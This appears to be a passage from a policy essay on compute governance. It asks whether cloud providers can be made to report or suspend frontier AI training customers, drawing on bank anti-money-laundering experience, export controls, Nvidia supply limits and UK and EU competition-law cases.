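In late 2026, the last row is the most realistic for ordinary chips in a good location. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, and rental prices for its older chips rose 30 to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). He was trying to reassure investors, so his claim deserves some caution. A provider would also find it much harder to replace a tenant using 800,000 chips than one using 8,000. A regulator would have the most influence over providers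 during a shortage, and could lose it quickly if demand fell.

By this test, reporting is easier to enforce than suspension. A report costs the provider profit only if the customer leaves or the government stops the customer's work. If there is a 5% chance of that, the expected loss is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. If the authority detects 20% of unreported cases, the penalty must exceed $500 million. If it can check reports against electricity use and chip purchases, and so detects 80%, the threshold falls to $125 million.

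A direct order to suspend also changes the calculation. The authority knows whether the provider has received the order and can check whether the chips are still running, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and a penalty just above $2 billion would be enough in the basic example. This is a strong argument for having the government decide on suspensions and the provider carry them out. A provider asked to act on its own suspicions would take a large loss by suspending the customer, and its failure to do so would be hard to prove.

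### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the best evidence on how intermediaries behave because they have had to identify customers and report suspicious activity for decades. A 2020 US Government Accountability Office report on 11 banks found that complying with these requirements accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample was too small to represent all banks, but the difference makes sense because much of the cost is fixed.

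Banks also file far more reports than the police can follow up. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed around 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. The institute was campaigning for lighter rules, and the 4% figure understates the reports' value because investigators also search old reports without telling the bank.

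Előd Takáts offered an explanation in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but little or no cost for reporting an innocent one. When the fine is very high, the bank reports almost everything, and its reports no longer help the government tell suspicious transactions from ordinary ones. A compute regulator that kept raising F in the incentive test could get the same result if providers had to judge what was suspicious, though a numerical threshold mostly avoids this.

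Banks also respond by dropping customers who might cause trouble, which they call de-risking. In a 2016 working paper for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki compared payments between countries before and after an international body listed a country as having weak money-laundering controls. The number of payments the country received fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. The lost payments include those involving innocent people and businesses as well as criminals.

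Banks sometimes act on a specific warning. In December 2024, a bank declined payments connected with a Russian customer of Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes equipment for can factories. The company kept exporting and asked the customer to reissue its orders in a partner's name. BIS later fined Container Manufacturing $1 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*. But the parts were worth only about $265,000, so the bank lost little by refusing.

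The evidence is weakest on whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) combined published estimates and concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with them costs more than 100 times the amount recovered from criminals. The estimates of criminal income are little better than guesses, and the calculation can't count crimes that the rules deterred. The paper does show that decades of expensive reporting have led to little visible recovery of criminal money.

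Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran an experiment to test whether intermediaries check identities. Posing as consultants, they sent about 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up hard-to-trace companies. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States, probably because they had faced more pressure. The study tested firms that register companies, not banks, and none of those firms risked losing a large client by asking for a passport.

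The comparison between banks and cloud providers fails mainly because cloud providers would report on far fewer customers. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. If ten cloud providers each reported every month on 30 large customers, the authority would receive 3,600 reports a year, and a small team could read them all. Over-reporting would not matter much, and officials could call a customer whose figures looked odd. Frontier developers are also easier to identify than money launderers, who try to hide who they are, because they are well-known companies with public offices.

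Suspension is harder when a provider has few customers, though. A bank loses little by closing one account out of a million, but Microsoft couldn't easily replace OpenAI's business. De-risking, or dropping customers who might create legal trouble, would therefore affect small or foreign customers long before it affected the developers that safety rules are mainly meant to cover.

### Suspensions by cloud providers so far

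Cloud companies have cut off customers for legal or political reasons. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it in July 2025. Microsoft restored the services within days, when Nayara went to court. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

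These cases show that suspending a customer is technically simple and that providers will do it under enough pressure. None of the customers accounted for a noticeable share of the provider's revenue. In the Israeli case, Microsoft acted after journalists published the facts, which raised both the chance of detection and the consequences of doing nothing.

Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud is a useful test of the opposite case, when hardly anyone was watching. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese procurement documents and reported in August 2024 that the university had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on access to servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, bought through a Chinese intermediary. The documents also showed other Chinese institutions seeking restricted technology through American clouds.

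At $4 per chip-hour, $28,000 would pay for a server with eight chips for about five weeks. Amazon had no commercial reason to protect such a small customer, so the case is very weak evidence of whether it would suspend a large one. Renting the chips was apparently legal, and Amazon told Reuters that it complied with US law. The university's purchase went unnoticed because no rule required anyone to check who the intermediary was buying for.

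The case is more useful as a guide to detection. Reuters found the university because Chinese public institutions publish their purchases, which private companies do not. An enforcer that relied on journalists would therefore mostly catch customers whose purchases are public. Besides requiring resellers to name the end customer, the enforcer could occasionally test providers with invented customers, as Findley and his colleagues did.

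### Sanctions on a provider too important to suspend

A regulator could not credibly threaten to shut down Amazon, Microsoft or Google's whole cloud, because this would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the violation. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in Virginia disrupted services including Signal, Snapchat, several British banks and the UK tax authority for much of a day, and a deliberate suspension would last longer.

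Arthur Andersen's collapse explains why governments hesitate to prosecute even companies that are less essential. US prosecutors charged the firm in 2002 with obstructing the Enron investigation. Andersen lost most of its clients and stopped auditing public companies within months, which left four large accounting firms instead of five. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. When prosecutors found in 2012 that HSBC had let Mexican drug cartels move money through its accounts, the bank paid $1.9 billion and accepted an outside monitor but avoided a criminal conviction.

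There are several smaller sanctions, most of which regulators have already used in other industries:

| Sanction | Earlier use | Main weakness for a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Fine based on the contract's value | BIS fined Applied Materials twice the value of its shipments | The provider may treat a small fine as a cost |
| Export ban that starts only after a further failure | BIS suspended a three-year ban on Applied Materials while it pays and completes audits | BIS may be afraid to activate it |
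| Cap on growth | The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets from 2018 to 2025 | A cap on AI capacity could worsen a shortage |
| Ban on new high-risk customers | UK regulators restricted Starling Bank in 2021 | Starling opened over 54,000 such accounts anyway |
| Outside monitor | HSBC had one for five years | The monitor needs access to confidential systems |

The growth cap looks the most promising for a hyperscaler. A regulator could bar the provider from deploying new AI chips, or from signing contracts above a certain size, until an auditor confirmed that its customer records were reliable. Existing customers such as hospitals, banks and shops would keep their service. The cap would hurt the provider quickly because rivals could take the new business and investors would see the effect in its accounts.

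Such a cap would need a new law in most places. Bank regulators can impose one because banks operate under licences and continuous supervision. No US agency has comparable powers over cloud companies. BIS's closest equivalent is a denial of export privileges, which would restrict a provider's expansion abroad but have much less effect on its US data centres.

Regulators can also limit an order to the affected part of the business. An order to stop one customer's training cluster, or freeze sales from one site, would interrupt fewer other services than an order against the whole company. Such narrow orders are more practical for frontier clusters than for ordinary cloud work, because frontier clusters are often separate buildings used by a single developer. Preserving the latest saved state of a stopped run would let the developer resume it if the suspension proved wrong.

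### Cutting off the supply of chips

A supplier can refuse to sell an operator more chips while leaving its existing services running. This can hurt an operator that plans to grow much more than any likely fine. CoreWeave, for example, expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, mostly on capacity for future customers, and needs Nvidia's hardware to deliver that capacity.

In April 2018, BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, put $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. The ban was politically difficult to maintain because it endangered the whole company.

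Nvidia has reportedly used its supply as a sanction. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had told data centre companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new agreements. Nvidia did not confirm it publicly.

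That limit would have been very loose for a large operator, since one with 280,000 chips could have rented about 137,000 of them to Chinese companies and still complied. The export rule that followed two weeks later requires a licence above roughly 758 H100s. A share-based limit mostly restricts small operators that specialise in Chinese customers, while a fixed limit also restricts large operators that do only a small part of their business with them.

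Nvidia also added conditions that are closer to monitoring. It cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half and required some Southeast Asian providers to use its tracking software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A supplier that tracks its chips can notice when they move to another site, but it won't know which customer is using them unless the operator tells it.

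After the export rule took effect, chip sellers went further than the law required. They warned specialist AI clouds that they would refuse to supply any company that rented any capacity to Chinese customers, according to CNBC's sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* also describes a Financial Times report that Nvidia had paused server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

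This is the same de-risking seen in banking, and it follows from the incentive test. A seller loses little by refusing a buyer because it can find another, whereas supplying the wrong data centre could bring a large fine or a ban on its own exports. It has no reason to work out whether a small Chinese customer is below the legal threshold. This may suit an enforcer that wants to stop all such rentals, but one that wants records will get fewer, because the customers will go to operators with other sources of chips.

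The threat of losing Nvidia's chips is weakest against the companies that matter most to a safety rule. Google and Amazon design many of their own AI chips, so Nvidia alone can't stop their growth. Nvidia also depends on large customers. Two direct buyers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025, although direct buyers may be server makers that resell the chips. Nvidia would lose little revenue by cutting off a small operator in Johor, but cutting off Microsoft would mean losing a major customer, as suspending OpenAI would for a cloud provider.

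Letting a private supplier decide also creates problems. A company that loses its chips after a phone call has no written decision to challenge and no appeal. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, so CoreWeave's rivals could reasonably wonder whether Nvidia would treat everyone alike. A government order with published reasons would be slower but easier to defend, and BIS can already notify companies in writing that specific shipments need a licence.

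A large test of whether a provider would suspend a major customer may come by 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing services to get a licence under the new export rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centres, which is more than a hundred times the threshold if the chips are as fast as H100s. If that service is running and BIS refuses a licence, Oracle will have to choose between a very large customer and its future supply of chips for foreign sites.

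## Choosing which competition-law tools to use

With few changes, a safety regulator could borrow competition authorities' powers to demand information. But it shouldn't choose which companies to regulate based on market power, as those authorities usually do, because a provider with very little market power could still host a dangerous training run.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids companies from colluding, merging or exploiting a strong position in ways that harm competition. Newer laws on digital markets also impose ongoing duties on the largest technology companies. Authorities mostly look for high prices, limited choice and weak innovation, none of which indicates whether an AI model is dangerous. Even if many cloud providers competed on price, one could still rent chips to a developer that had skipped its safety tests.

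A competition authority therefore can't order safety reports just because it already regulates the right companies. Under the UK's digital markets law, for example, any conduct the authority requires must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The best counterargument is that competition and safety regulators need much of the same information, such as who rents from whom and how hard it would be for customers to switch providers. Their goals may also overlap. The CMA wants customers to be able to use several clouds partly so that they can keep working when one fails, and a safety regulator that might have to suspend a provider would want that too. Even with this overlap, a legislature would still have to create the safety duty.

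### Market definition and dominance

Before an authority can call a company powerful, it has to decide which products compete with each other. It normally uses the hypothetical monopolist test. The authority imagines that one company controls a group of products and asks whether that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the authority adds the products they would switch to and asks again. The share of sales the company could lose before the price rise stopped paying is:

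critical loss = x ÷ (x + m)

Here x is the price rise and m is the profit margin before the rise, both as percentages of the old price. With a 5% rise and a 20% margin, the critical loss is 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. If the company would lose more than 20% of its sales, the market is wider than the authority first assumed.

A safety regulator can use the same reasoning to find out where customers would go if a group of providers started reporting them. The critical loss doesn't help it, though, because losing 1% of sales would hardly affect a cloud company, but the rule would fail at its main purpose if that 1% were a frontier training run. The regulator should list every destination with enough chips for such a run, even if few customers would go there.

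Market shares also tend to leave out self-supply, which can change them greatly. In *United States v. Alcoa* (1945), the trial judge put the aluminium maker's share at about 33%, leaving out the metal the company made into finished products itself. The appeals court calculated that including this metal would raise the share to about 64%. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, made a similar point about self-supply when it argued to the FTC that cloud competition is intense. It said that cloud companies compete with their customers' own computing departments as well as with each other.

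Competition authorities can include self-supply, meaning capacity a company builds for its own use, where it limits what sellers charge. Meta's data centres may have little effect on cloud prices if Meta would never rent them out, but a safety regulator should still count them in full.

Dominance, the EU's term for a strong and lasting market position, is even harder to apply to compute monitoring. EU courts presume that a company with at least half of a market is dominant. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* gives European Commission figures of 30% for AWS and 25% for Azure, so the presumption wouldn't apply to either. The Commission could try to prove dominance with other evidence, but the law only forbids abusing a dominant position, and failing to report a customer's training run isn't such an abuse.

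### Designating the largest companies

Designation avoids part of this problem. An authority decides once that a company is powerful enough to need special rules. The company must then follow those rules, and the authority doesn't have to bring a new case for each violation. The UK gives these companies "strategic market status" (SMS), and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) calls them "gatekeepers". The last column shows a simple alternative for a safety rule, with an invented threshold.

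| | UK strategic market status | EU Digital Markets Act | Capacity-based safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Substantial and entrenched market power, and a strategically important position | Important gateway between businesses and users, with an entrenched position | Operates more than 5,000 H100 equivalents |
| Size | Turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | €7.5 billion of EU turnover or €75 billion of market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users; the Commission can also designate companies that fall short | No financial threshold |
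| Time to decide | Nine months | About 12 months for companies below the thresholds | None; the duty starts at the threshold |
| Purpose of the duties | Fair dealing, open choices, trust and transparency | Fair markets that rivals can enter | Oversight of large training runs |

A market-power threshold exempts the small providers that a risky customer may move to. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $15 billion a year, well below the UK's threshold for worldwide turnover. Its UK revenue is almost certainly below the alternative threshold of £1 billion, so the CMA could not designate it even if it hosted the world's largest training run. A data-centre operator in Johor would fall even further below both thresholds.

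This objection rules out using designation alone, but a safety duty can bind every provider above a capacity threshold, whatever its market share. The remaining difficulty is the cost to smaller providers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Effects of Cloud Market Concentration* (2022) warns that they may struggle to comply with a different kind of rule, on the commercial use of customer data. Suppose that full identity checks and reports cost a provider $500,000 a year. An operator that rents out 5,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour earns about $88 million, so the cost is 0.6% of its revenue. For an operator with 320 chips, it is 9%. The smaller operator should only have to file the one-line reports needed to add up its customers' use.

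Designation would work better as a second tier. Every bank has to identify its customers, and the few whose failure could damage the whole financial system face extra rules. A compute authority could similarly assign the largest providers an outside monitor or inspect them more often.

Two DMA duties are worth copying for this tier. A gatekeeper must have a compliance department that is independent of its business units and reports directly to top management. This would help because a provider's sales team may not want to report a valuable customer. A gatekeeper also can't use business customers' private data to compete with them. Google, for instance, would have to keep what it learned from monitoring Anthropic away from the people developing Gemini.

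### Switching and interoperability remedies

Switching remedies reduce the cost of moving to another provider, and interoperability remedies make different providers' services work together. Both help customers who want a better deal, but they also make it easier to leave a monitored provider. Lower egress fees alone would make little difference to a frontier developer's decision to leave, but a remedy that also ended long-term spending commitments could affect it greatly.

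Easier switching can also help enforcement, because compliant customers can leave a provider that breaks the rules. For example, a regulator might want to bar a provider from serving any customer with more than 1,000 chips. If the 200 affected customers need a year to move, the regulator will hesitate, or allow a long transition during which the violations continue. The threat is more believable if they can move in two months, which gives the provider more reason to comply. This only works when other providers have spare chips, so it would be least useful during a shortage.

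Banking shows that easy switching and close supervision can coexist. The UK's Current Account Switch Service moves a customer's account and regular payments to a new bank within seven working days, and the new bank still checks who the customer is. A criminal gains nothing from quick switching if every bank must make the same checks. Governments should therefore bind all cloud providers to compute-monitoring rules before making it easier to switch between them, or at least do both together. The EU is doing the reverse. Its switching charges end in January 2027, but no EU law requires a cloud company to report a training run.

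Interoperability work could also make providers' records easier to compare. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already support FOCUS, an open format for cloud billing data that lets customers combine bills from several providers. A compute authority could add fields to FOCUS for the type of chip, the number reserved and the customer's parent company. That would be much cheaper than asking each provider to design its own report.

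### Duties to supply

A duty to supply stops a powerful company from shutting out a rival or customer that depends on it. US courts rarely impose one. In the EU, under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company normally has to supply a customer only if the customer can't do without the product, the refusal would eliminate competition, and the company has no objective justification. A frontier developer that AWS turned away would probably lose such a case because it could go to Google or Oracle.

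Ramzanali (2025), who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US research centre, proposes a much broader duty in *How to Regulate the Cloud*. His sample federal law would forbid cloud providers to discriminate on access, price or quality among similar customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use". It would also require providers to publish their policies on denying service.

A duty to supply customers for lawful use seems to conflict with a duty to refuse service. A provider can refuse a customer that violates a compute-monitoring rule, because that customer is not seeking lawful use. But when a provider suspects a violation and can't prove it, suspending the developer might break the supply rule, and continuing to serve it might break the safety rule.

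EU law on bank accounts is a good model. Since 2016 banks have had to offer a basic account to any consumer who lives legally in the EU, but they must refuse if opening it would break anti-money-laundering law. Similarly, in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier for app developers to demand access but accepted that Google could refuse if access would endanger the platform's security.

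The law could require compute providers to serve any customer that passes the identity checks and to refuse a customer when the authority orders it in writing. In doubtful cases, the provider could pause new capacity for, say, ten working days while the authority decides, so that it never has to choose between violating the duty to serve and violating the monitoring rules.

A safety regulator has its own reason to want a duty to supply. De-risking, where providers turn away customers they consider risky, pushes small and foreign customers towards less careful suppliers. Requiring monitored providers to serve these customers would keep more of their computing on record.

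### Merger control and structural separation

Competition authorities review mergers to stop companies from gaining market power by buying their rivals. A safety regulator would care more about deals between cloud companies and AI developers, because a provider that owns part of a customer has more to lose by reporting that customer. The regulator would want advance notice of such deals and the power to attach conditions, such as giving an outside auditor access to the usage records.

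Merger control has worked poorly for these deals. The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. Fifteen months later it decided it couldn't review the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It also found it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A $300 billion contract to rent chips creates at least as much dependence as a small shareholding, but it doesn't count as a merger.

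Governments can add other grounds for intervening. In 2008 UK ministers made financial stability one of the public interests that can override competition concerns, so that Lloyds TSB could take over HBOS, a failing bank. Ministers could add AI safety in the same way, but the power would apply only when companies merge.

Structural separation goes further and bans common ownership of certain businesses. US law has separated railways from coal mines and banks from other kinds of commerce. Ramzanali would separate infrastructure and platform services from the AI models, applications and finished software that depend on them. The companies could not share staff or board members. He argues that shareholders might even gain, because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts.

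Separation could greatly increase the share of frontier training that runs through an outside provider. If Google's cloud business became a separate company and kept the chips that Google DeepMind uses, the rented share of the five largest US developers' compute would rise from about 48% to 74%, on end-of-2025 figures. Also separating SpaceX's data centres from its models would raise it to 84%. Meta would still own the remaining 16%, since Ramzanali excludes companies that build computing power only for their own use.

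The result depends on who keeps the chips. If Google moved DeepMind's chips to the AI side before the split, DeepMind would have a private cloud that the law doesn't cover, and the share would stay at 48%. SpaceX could avoid the law by ending its rentals. It would be simpler to apply the reporting duty to everyone who operates enough chips.

Separation would also be slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Starting such a process just for a compute-monitoring rule is hard to justify, but if a government separates cloud companies for other reasons, a safety regulator should have a say in how the chips are divided.

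### Powers to demand information

Competition authorities can make companies answer questions without suspecting them of a violation. For its study of AI partnerships, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 and published its staff's findings a year later. The CMA went further and matched customer lists from the three big clouds, which is most of what a compute authority would have to do to add up one customer's use across them.

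The UK's digital markets law lets the CMA require a company it is investigating or has designated to produce new information, temporarily change its usual conduct, or perform a test. A compute authority could use a similar power to check a provider's records, for example by having the provider run 1,000 chips for a day and seeing whether the log shows 24,000 chip-hours.

A competition authority can't simply pass the information it collects to a safety regulator. The Commission may use what it collects under the DMA only for the purposes of that Act, and UK law makes it a crime for officials to disclose information of this kind without authority. The law would have to permit the transfer or, better, give the safety regulator its own powers to collect the information.

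Competition authorities also collect information for one case at a time. The CMA's switching data ended in 2023, and its final report came out in 2025. A two-year delay is acceptable for studying a market that changes slowly, but it is too long for a safety regulator monitoring training runs. Such a regulator needs regular reports and the power to demand more information when something looks wrong.

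### Negotiated commitments

An authority can also accept promises from a company instead of imposing duties on it. This is faster because the company doesn't fight the decision in court. How well it works depends on whether the authority can enforce the promises and whether anyone checks that the company keeps them.

In 2009 Microsoft gave the European Commission a binding commitment to show Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. An update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million users didn't see it over the next 14 months. The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance and learned of the failure from others. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. A regulator should not rely on a cloud provider's own reports about records that only the provider sees, since others would be less likely to notice a failure there than a missing choice screen.

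Commitments could still help a safety regulator before a law takes effect. Large providers could agree on a reporting format, test it and decide how to identify parent companies, but they would be much less likely to promise to suspend their best customers.

### The UK cloud case

The UK's investigation of cloud services is the best evidence of how quickly these tools work. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* lists the official dates up to July 2025.

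| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2022 | Ofcom opens a market study |
| 5 April 2023 | Ofcom publishes interim findings and proposes a full investigation |
| 5 October 2023 | Ofcom refers the market to the CMA |
| 19 September 2024 | The CMA extends its deadline by four months |
| 28 January 2025 | Provisional findings |
| 31 July 2025 | Final decision, which recommends giving priority to SMS investigations of AWS and Microsoft |
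| 31 March 2026 | The CMA's board chooses voluntary commitments on cloud and an investigation of Microsoft's business software |
| 16 October 2026 | The CMA proposes to designate Microsoft in business software |
| By February 2027 | Final decision on that designation |

The July 2025 decision found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power. It cited egress fees, technical barriers between clouds, and Microsoft's licensing, which makes some of its software more expensive to run on AWS or Google than on Azure. The investigation could only recommend that the CMA's board consider designating the two companies.

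The board instead accepted, for the time being, offers from AWS and Microsoft to reduce the cost of moving data, connect their data centres directly and give customers a way to request technical changes. It planned to review this after six months. The board found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which was one reason it decided to investigate the company's business software, including Windows, Office and databases. That investigation started in May.

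The law firm Steptoe calls the cloud settlement exceptional, even for an authority that had begun to prefer negotiation (*UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*). The head of Civo, a small British cloud company, doubts that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS rules will have any real effect (IT Pro, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). Kirkwood (2026) notes that several of the commitments reflect what the EU Data Act already requires (*UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*).

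The companies agreed to drop charges they already had to abolish in the EU, but they refused to change their licensing, which brings in money and helps Azure compete with its rivals. They would probably respond similarly to a voluntary compute-monitoring scheme, agreeing to keep records they already have and resisting anything that could lose them OpenAI's or Anthropic's business.

In October the CMA said that both companies were taking material steps on cloud, with more to come. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that the CMA still wants them to remove other barriers and may yet open a formal cloud investigation. Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud doesn't justify designation. Microsoft's reading goes too far, since the CMA's board chose to negotiate first and never withdrew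 the finding of market power.

The choice of regulator also attracted criticism. Doug Gurr, who chairs the CMA's board, used to work for Amazon. He stayed out of the decision, but Kirkwood reports that critics still think the authority has become softer on technology companies. A compute authority would face the same problem, because many of the people who understand large AI clusters have worked for the companies that own them.

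The board made its decision almost three and a half years after Ofcom began its study, and no cloud provider had a new binding duty by then. Formal designation would have taken longer, because an SMS investigation lasts nine months and Google's first conduct requirements for search came about eight months after its designation. If the CMA had opened a cloud investigation in March 2026 and moved at the same pace, the first requirements would have come in the second half of 2027, nearly five years after Ofcom began.

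If frontier training compute grows fourfold every year, it increases more than a hundredfold in three and a half years. If a safety regulator had to prove market power before it could write rules, those rules would arrive long after the training runs they were meant to cover had ended.

Most of the time spent on the UK case went into questions a safety regulator doesn't have to ask. It can count a provider's chips without showing that customers pay too much or find it hard to leave. Legislation can be slow too, though. The European Commission proposed the Data Act in February 2022 and its switching rules first applied in September 2025, so it took about as long as the UK case. But it did produce binding duties for every provider that serves EU customers. The American rule on remote access took effect at once because BIS already had powers over chip exports, although some of those powers are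 disputed. Legislators should therefore pass a compute-monitoring law before anybody needs to use it, and let the regulator change the threshold without a new law.

### The European Commission's cloud investigations

The European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act on 18 November 2025. It opened two to decide whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers, and the third to examine whether the Act's duties suit cloud services.

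Neither AWS nor Azure meets the numerical thresholds in the Digital Markets Act. Counting monthly users makes sense for a social network but is a poor measure of a service that sells computing power to businesses. The Commission can still designate a company as a gatekeeper based on other evidence, such as its size, its investment and how hard it is for customers to leave. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced on 25 June the preliminary view that both should be designated. Besides the usual evidence of lock-in, it noted that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud.

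By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not made a final decision. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* (30 November) cites two unnamed people who expect the Commission to designate both services within weeks. The two sources also expect new duties beyond those already in the DMA, but wouldn't describe them. The companies would have six months to comply, so a decision in mid-December would bind them from mid-June 2027, 19 months after the investigations began. That is much faster than the UK case, partly because the DMA already contains a list of duties.

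The third investigation could matter more in the long run. It should end with a report by about May 2027, and the Commission can then update the duties for cloud services. The Commission could require usage data in a standard format, which a safety regulator could later build on, but it can't require safety reports, because updated duties must still serve fair and open markets. The Act also lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty on grounds of public security, which would help if a switching or access rule obstructed a suspension order.

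Amazon argues that the DMA would add to Europe's regulatory burden and weaken its competitiveness, while Microsoft complains that the Commission has overlooked Google, according to Maruccia in *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*. Microsoft's complaint is self-interested, but it is a good one for safety purposes because Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and trains frontier models itself. The designations, backed by fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, would cover only two of the six companies that supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power.

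### Few providers or many

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a concentrated supply chain among the features that make compute a good target for regulation. If concentration helps regulators, then reducing it must make regulation harder. Some of the writing on compute governance therefore implies that governments should protect the largest clouds because they are easy to supervise, though hardly anyone argues this openly.

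Banking research offers another argument for this side. Michael Keeley found in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks took more risks as competition made their businesses less valuable. A company with a profitable business has more to lose by breaking the rules. That might make Microsoft more careful than a struggling operator with one large customer, but only if Microsoft believed that a government would take some of its business away. Later research on banks has produced mixed results.

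Ramzanali sees the same few companies as a danger. His *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the three leading cloud providers supply, invest in and compete with the AI companies that depend on them, and could choose winners in their own interest. He also raises security concerns. In October 2025, a fault at Azure took down the websites of Capital One, Alaska Airlines and Costco, and disrupted some of the pages on which Microsoft reports outages. Speakers at a 2023 FTC event had already raised concerns that relying on a handful of providers could compound security risks (FTC's *Cloud Computing* (2023)).

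The outages are good evidence that many services depend on a few clouds, but weak evidence about monitoring AI training. The conflict of interest matters more, because a provider could learn a competitor's plans while checking that competitor's chip use, or hesitate to report a company it partly owns. More providers would help only if some of them had no such conflict.

A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied to Ramzanali in Issues in Science and Technology. The fellow supports him on know-your-customer checks and wants providers to report what they find to the federal government. The reply answers the charge of surveillance by comparing the checks with those of banks, which don't show the government what people do with their money. This slightly overstates the privacy of banking, because banks' reports on suspicious transactions can describe what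 customers do with their money. The reply doesn't address Ramzanali's case for breaking up the companies. The fellow is worried about what the government can't see, and would presumably accept three large cloud providers if all three reported.

Ramzanali's own plan would give a safety regulator less than it might seem. Congress would tell BIS to finish its 2024 proposal on identity checks, which would cover only foreign customers, but to drop the part about reporting large training runs. He cites civil-society groups that considered the reporting part impractical and unsupported by proven risks.

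The third position is to regulate cloud companies as utilities, like electricity or telephone companies. Ramzanali's proposal also fits here, because it includes two classic utility rules: a duty to serve everyone on equal terms and a ban on owning related businesses. He compares the top three cloud companies' two-thirds share of their market with the 63% held by the top three US airlines and the 68% held by the top three US broadband companies. His law would apply to cloud companies of any size, because he thinks new companies should meet the same standards as old ones.

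Utility regulation is attractive for compute monitoring because a utility regulator supervises companies continuously, prescribes how they keep their accounts and can inspect their meters. Utility regulators also have long experience with disconnecting customers. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill before it disconnects them. A compute authority will need a similar procedure for suspensions, with a faster version for emergencies. Ramzanali would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, which would help the US government keep track of data centres.

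Some utility rules could work against the regulator. Ramzanali would ban both discounts for committed spending and priority access to scarce chips. This would make providers less dependent on a few enormous contracts, so they might be more willing to report the customers who hold them. But it could also weaken spending commitments, which are one of the main things that keep customers from leaving. And if the regulator set prices to guarantee a return on investment, as many electricity regulators do, providers would have a reason to build even more data centres.

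The case for keeping the market concentrated looks weak. Splitting AWS into three companies wouldn't create any new data centres to inspect, and 60 providers each sending one file a month would produce only 720 files a year. The authority would have more trouble matching customers across providers, but it would also have more independent figures to compare. Breaking up the big clouds isn't necessary for monitoring either. An open market becomes hard to supervise when the rule doesn't bind every provider, because a customer can avoid monitoring by using just one that is exempt.

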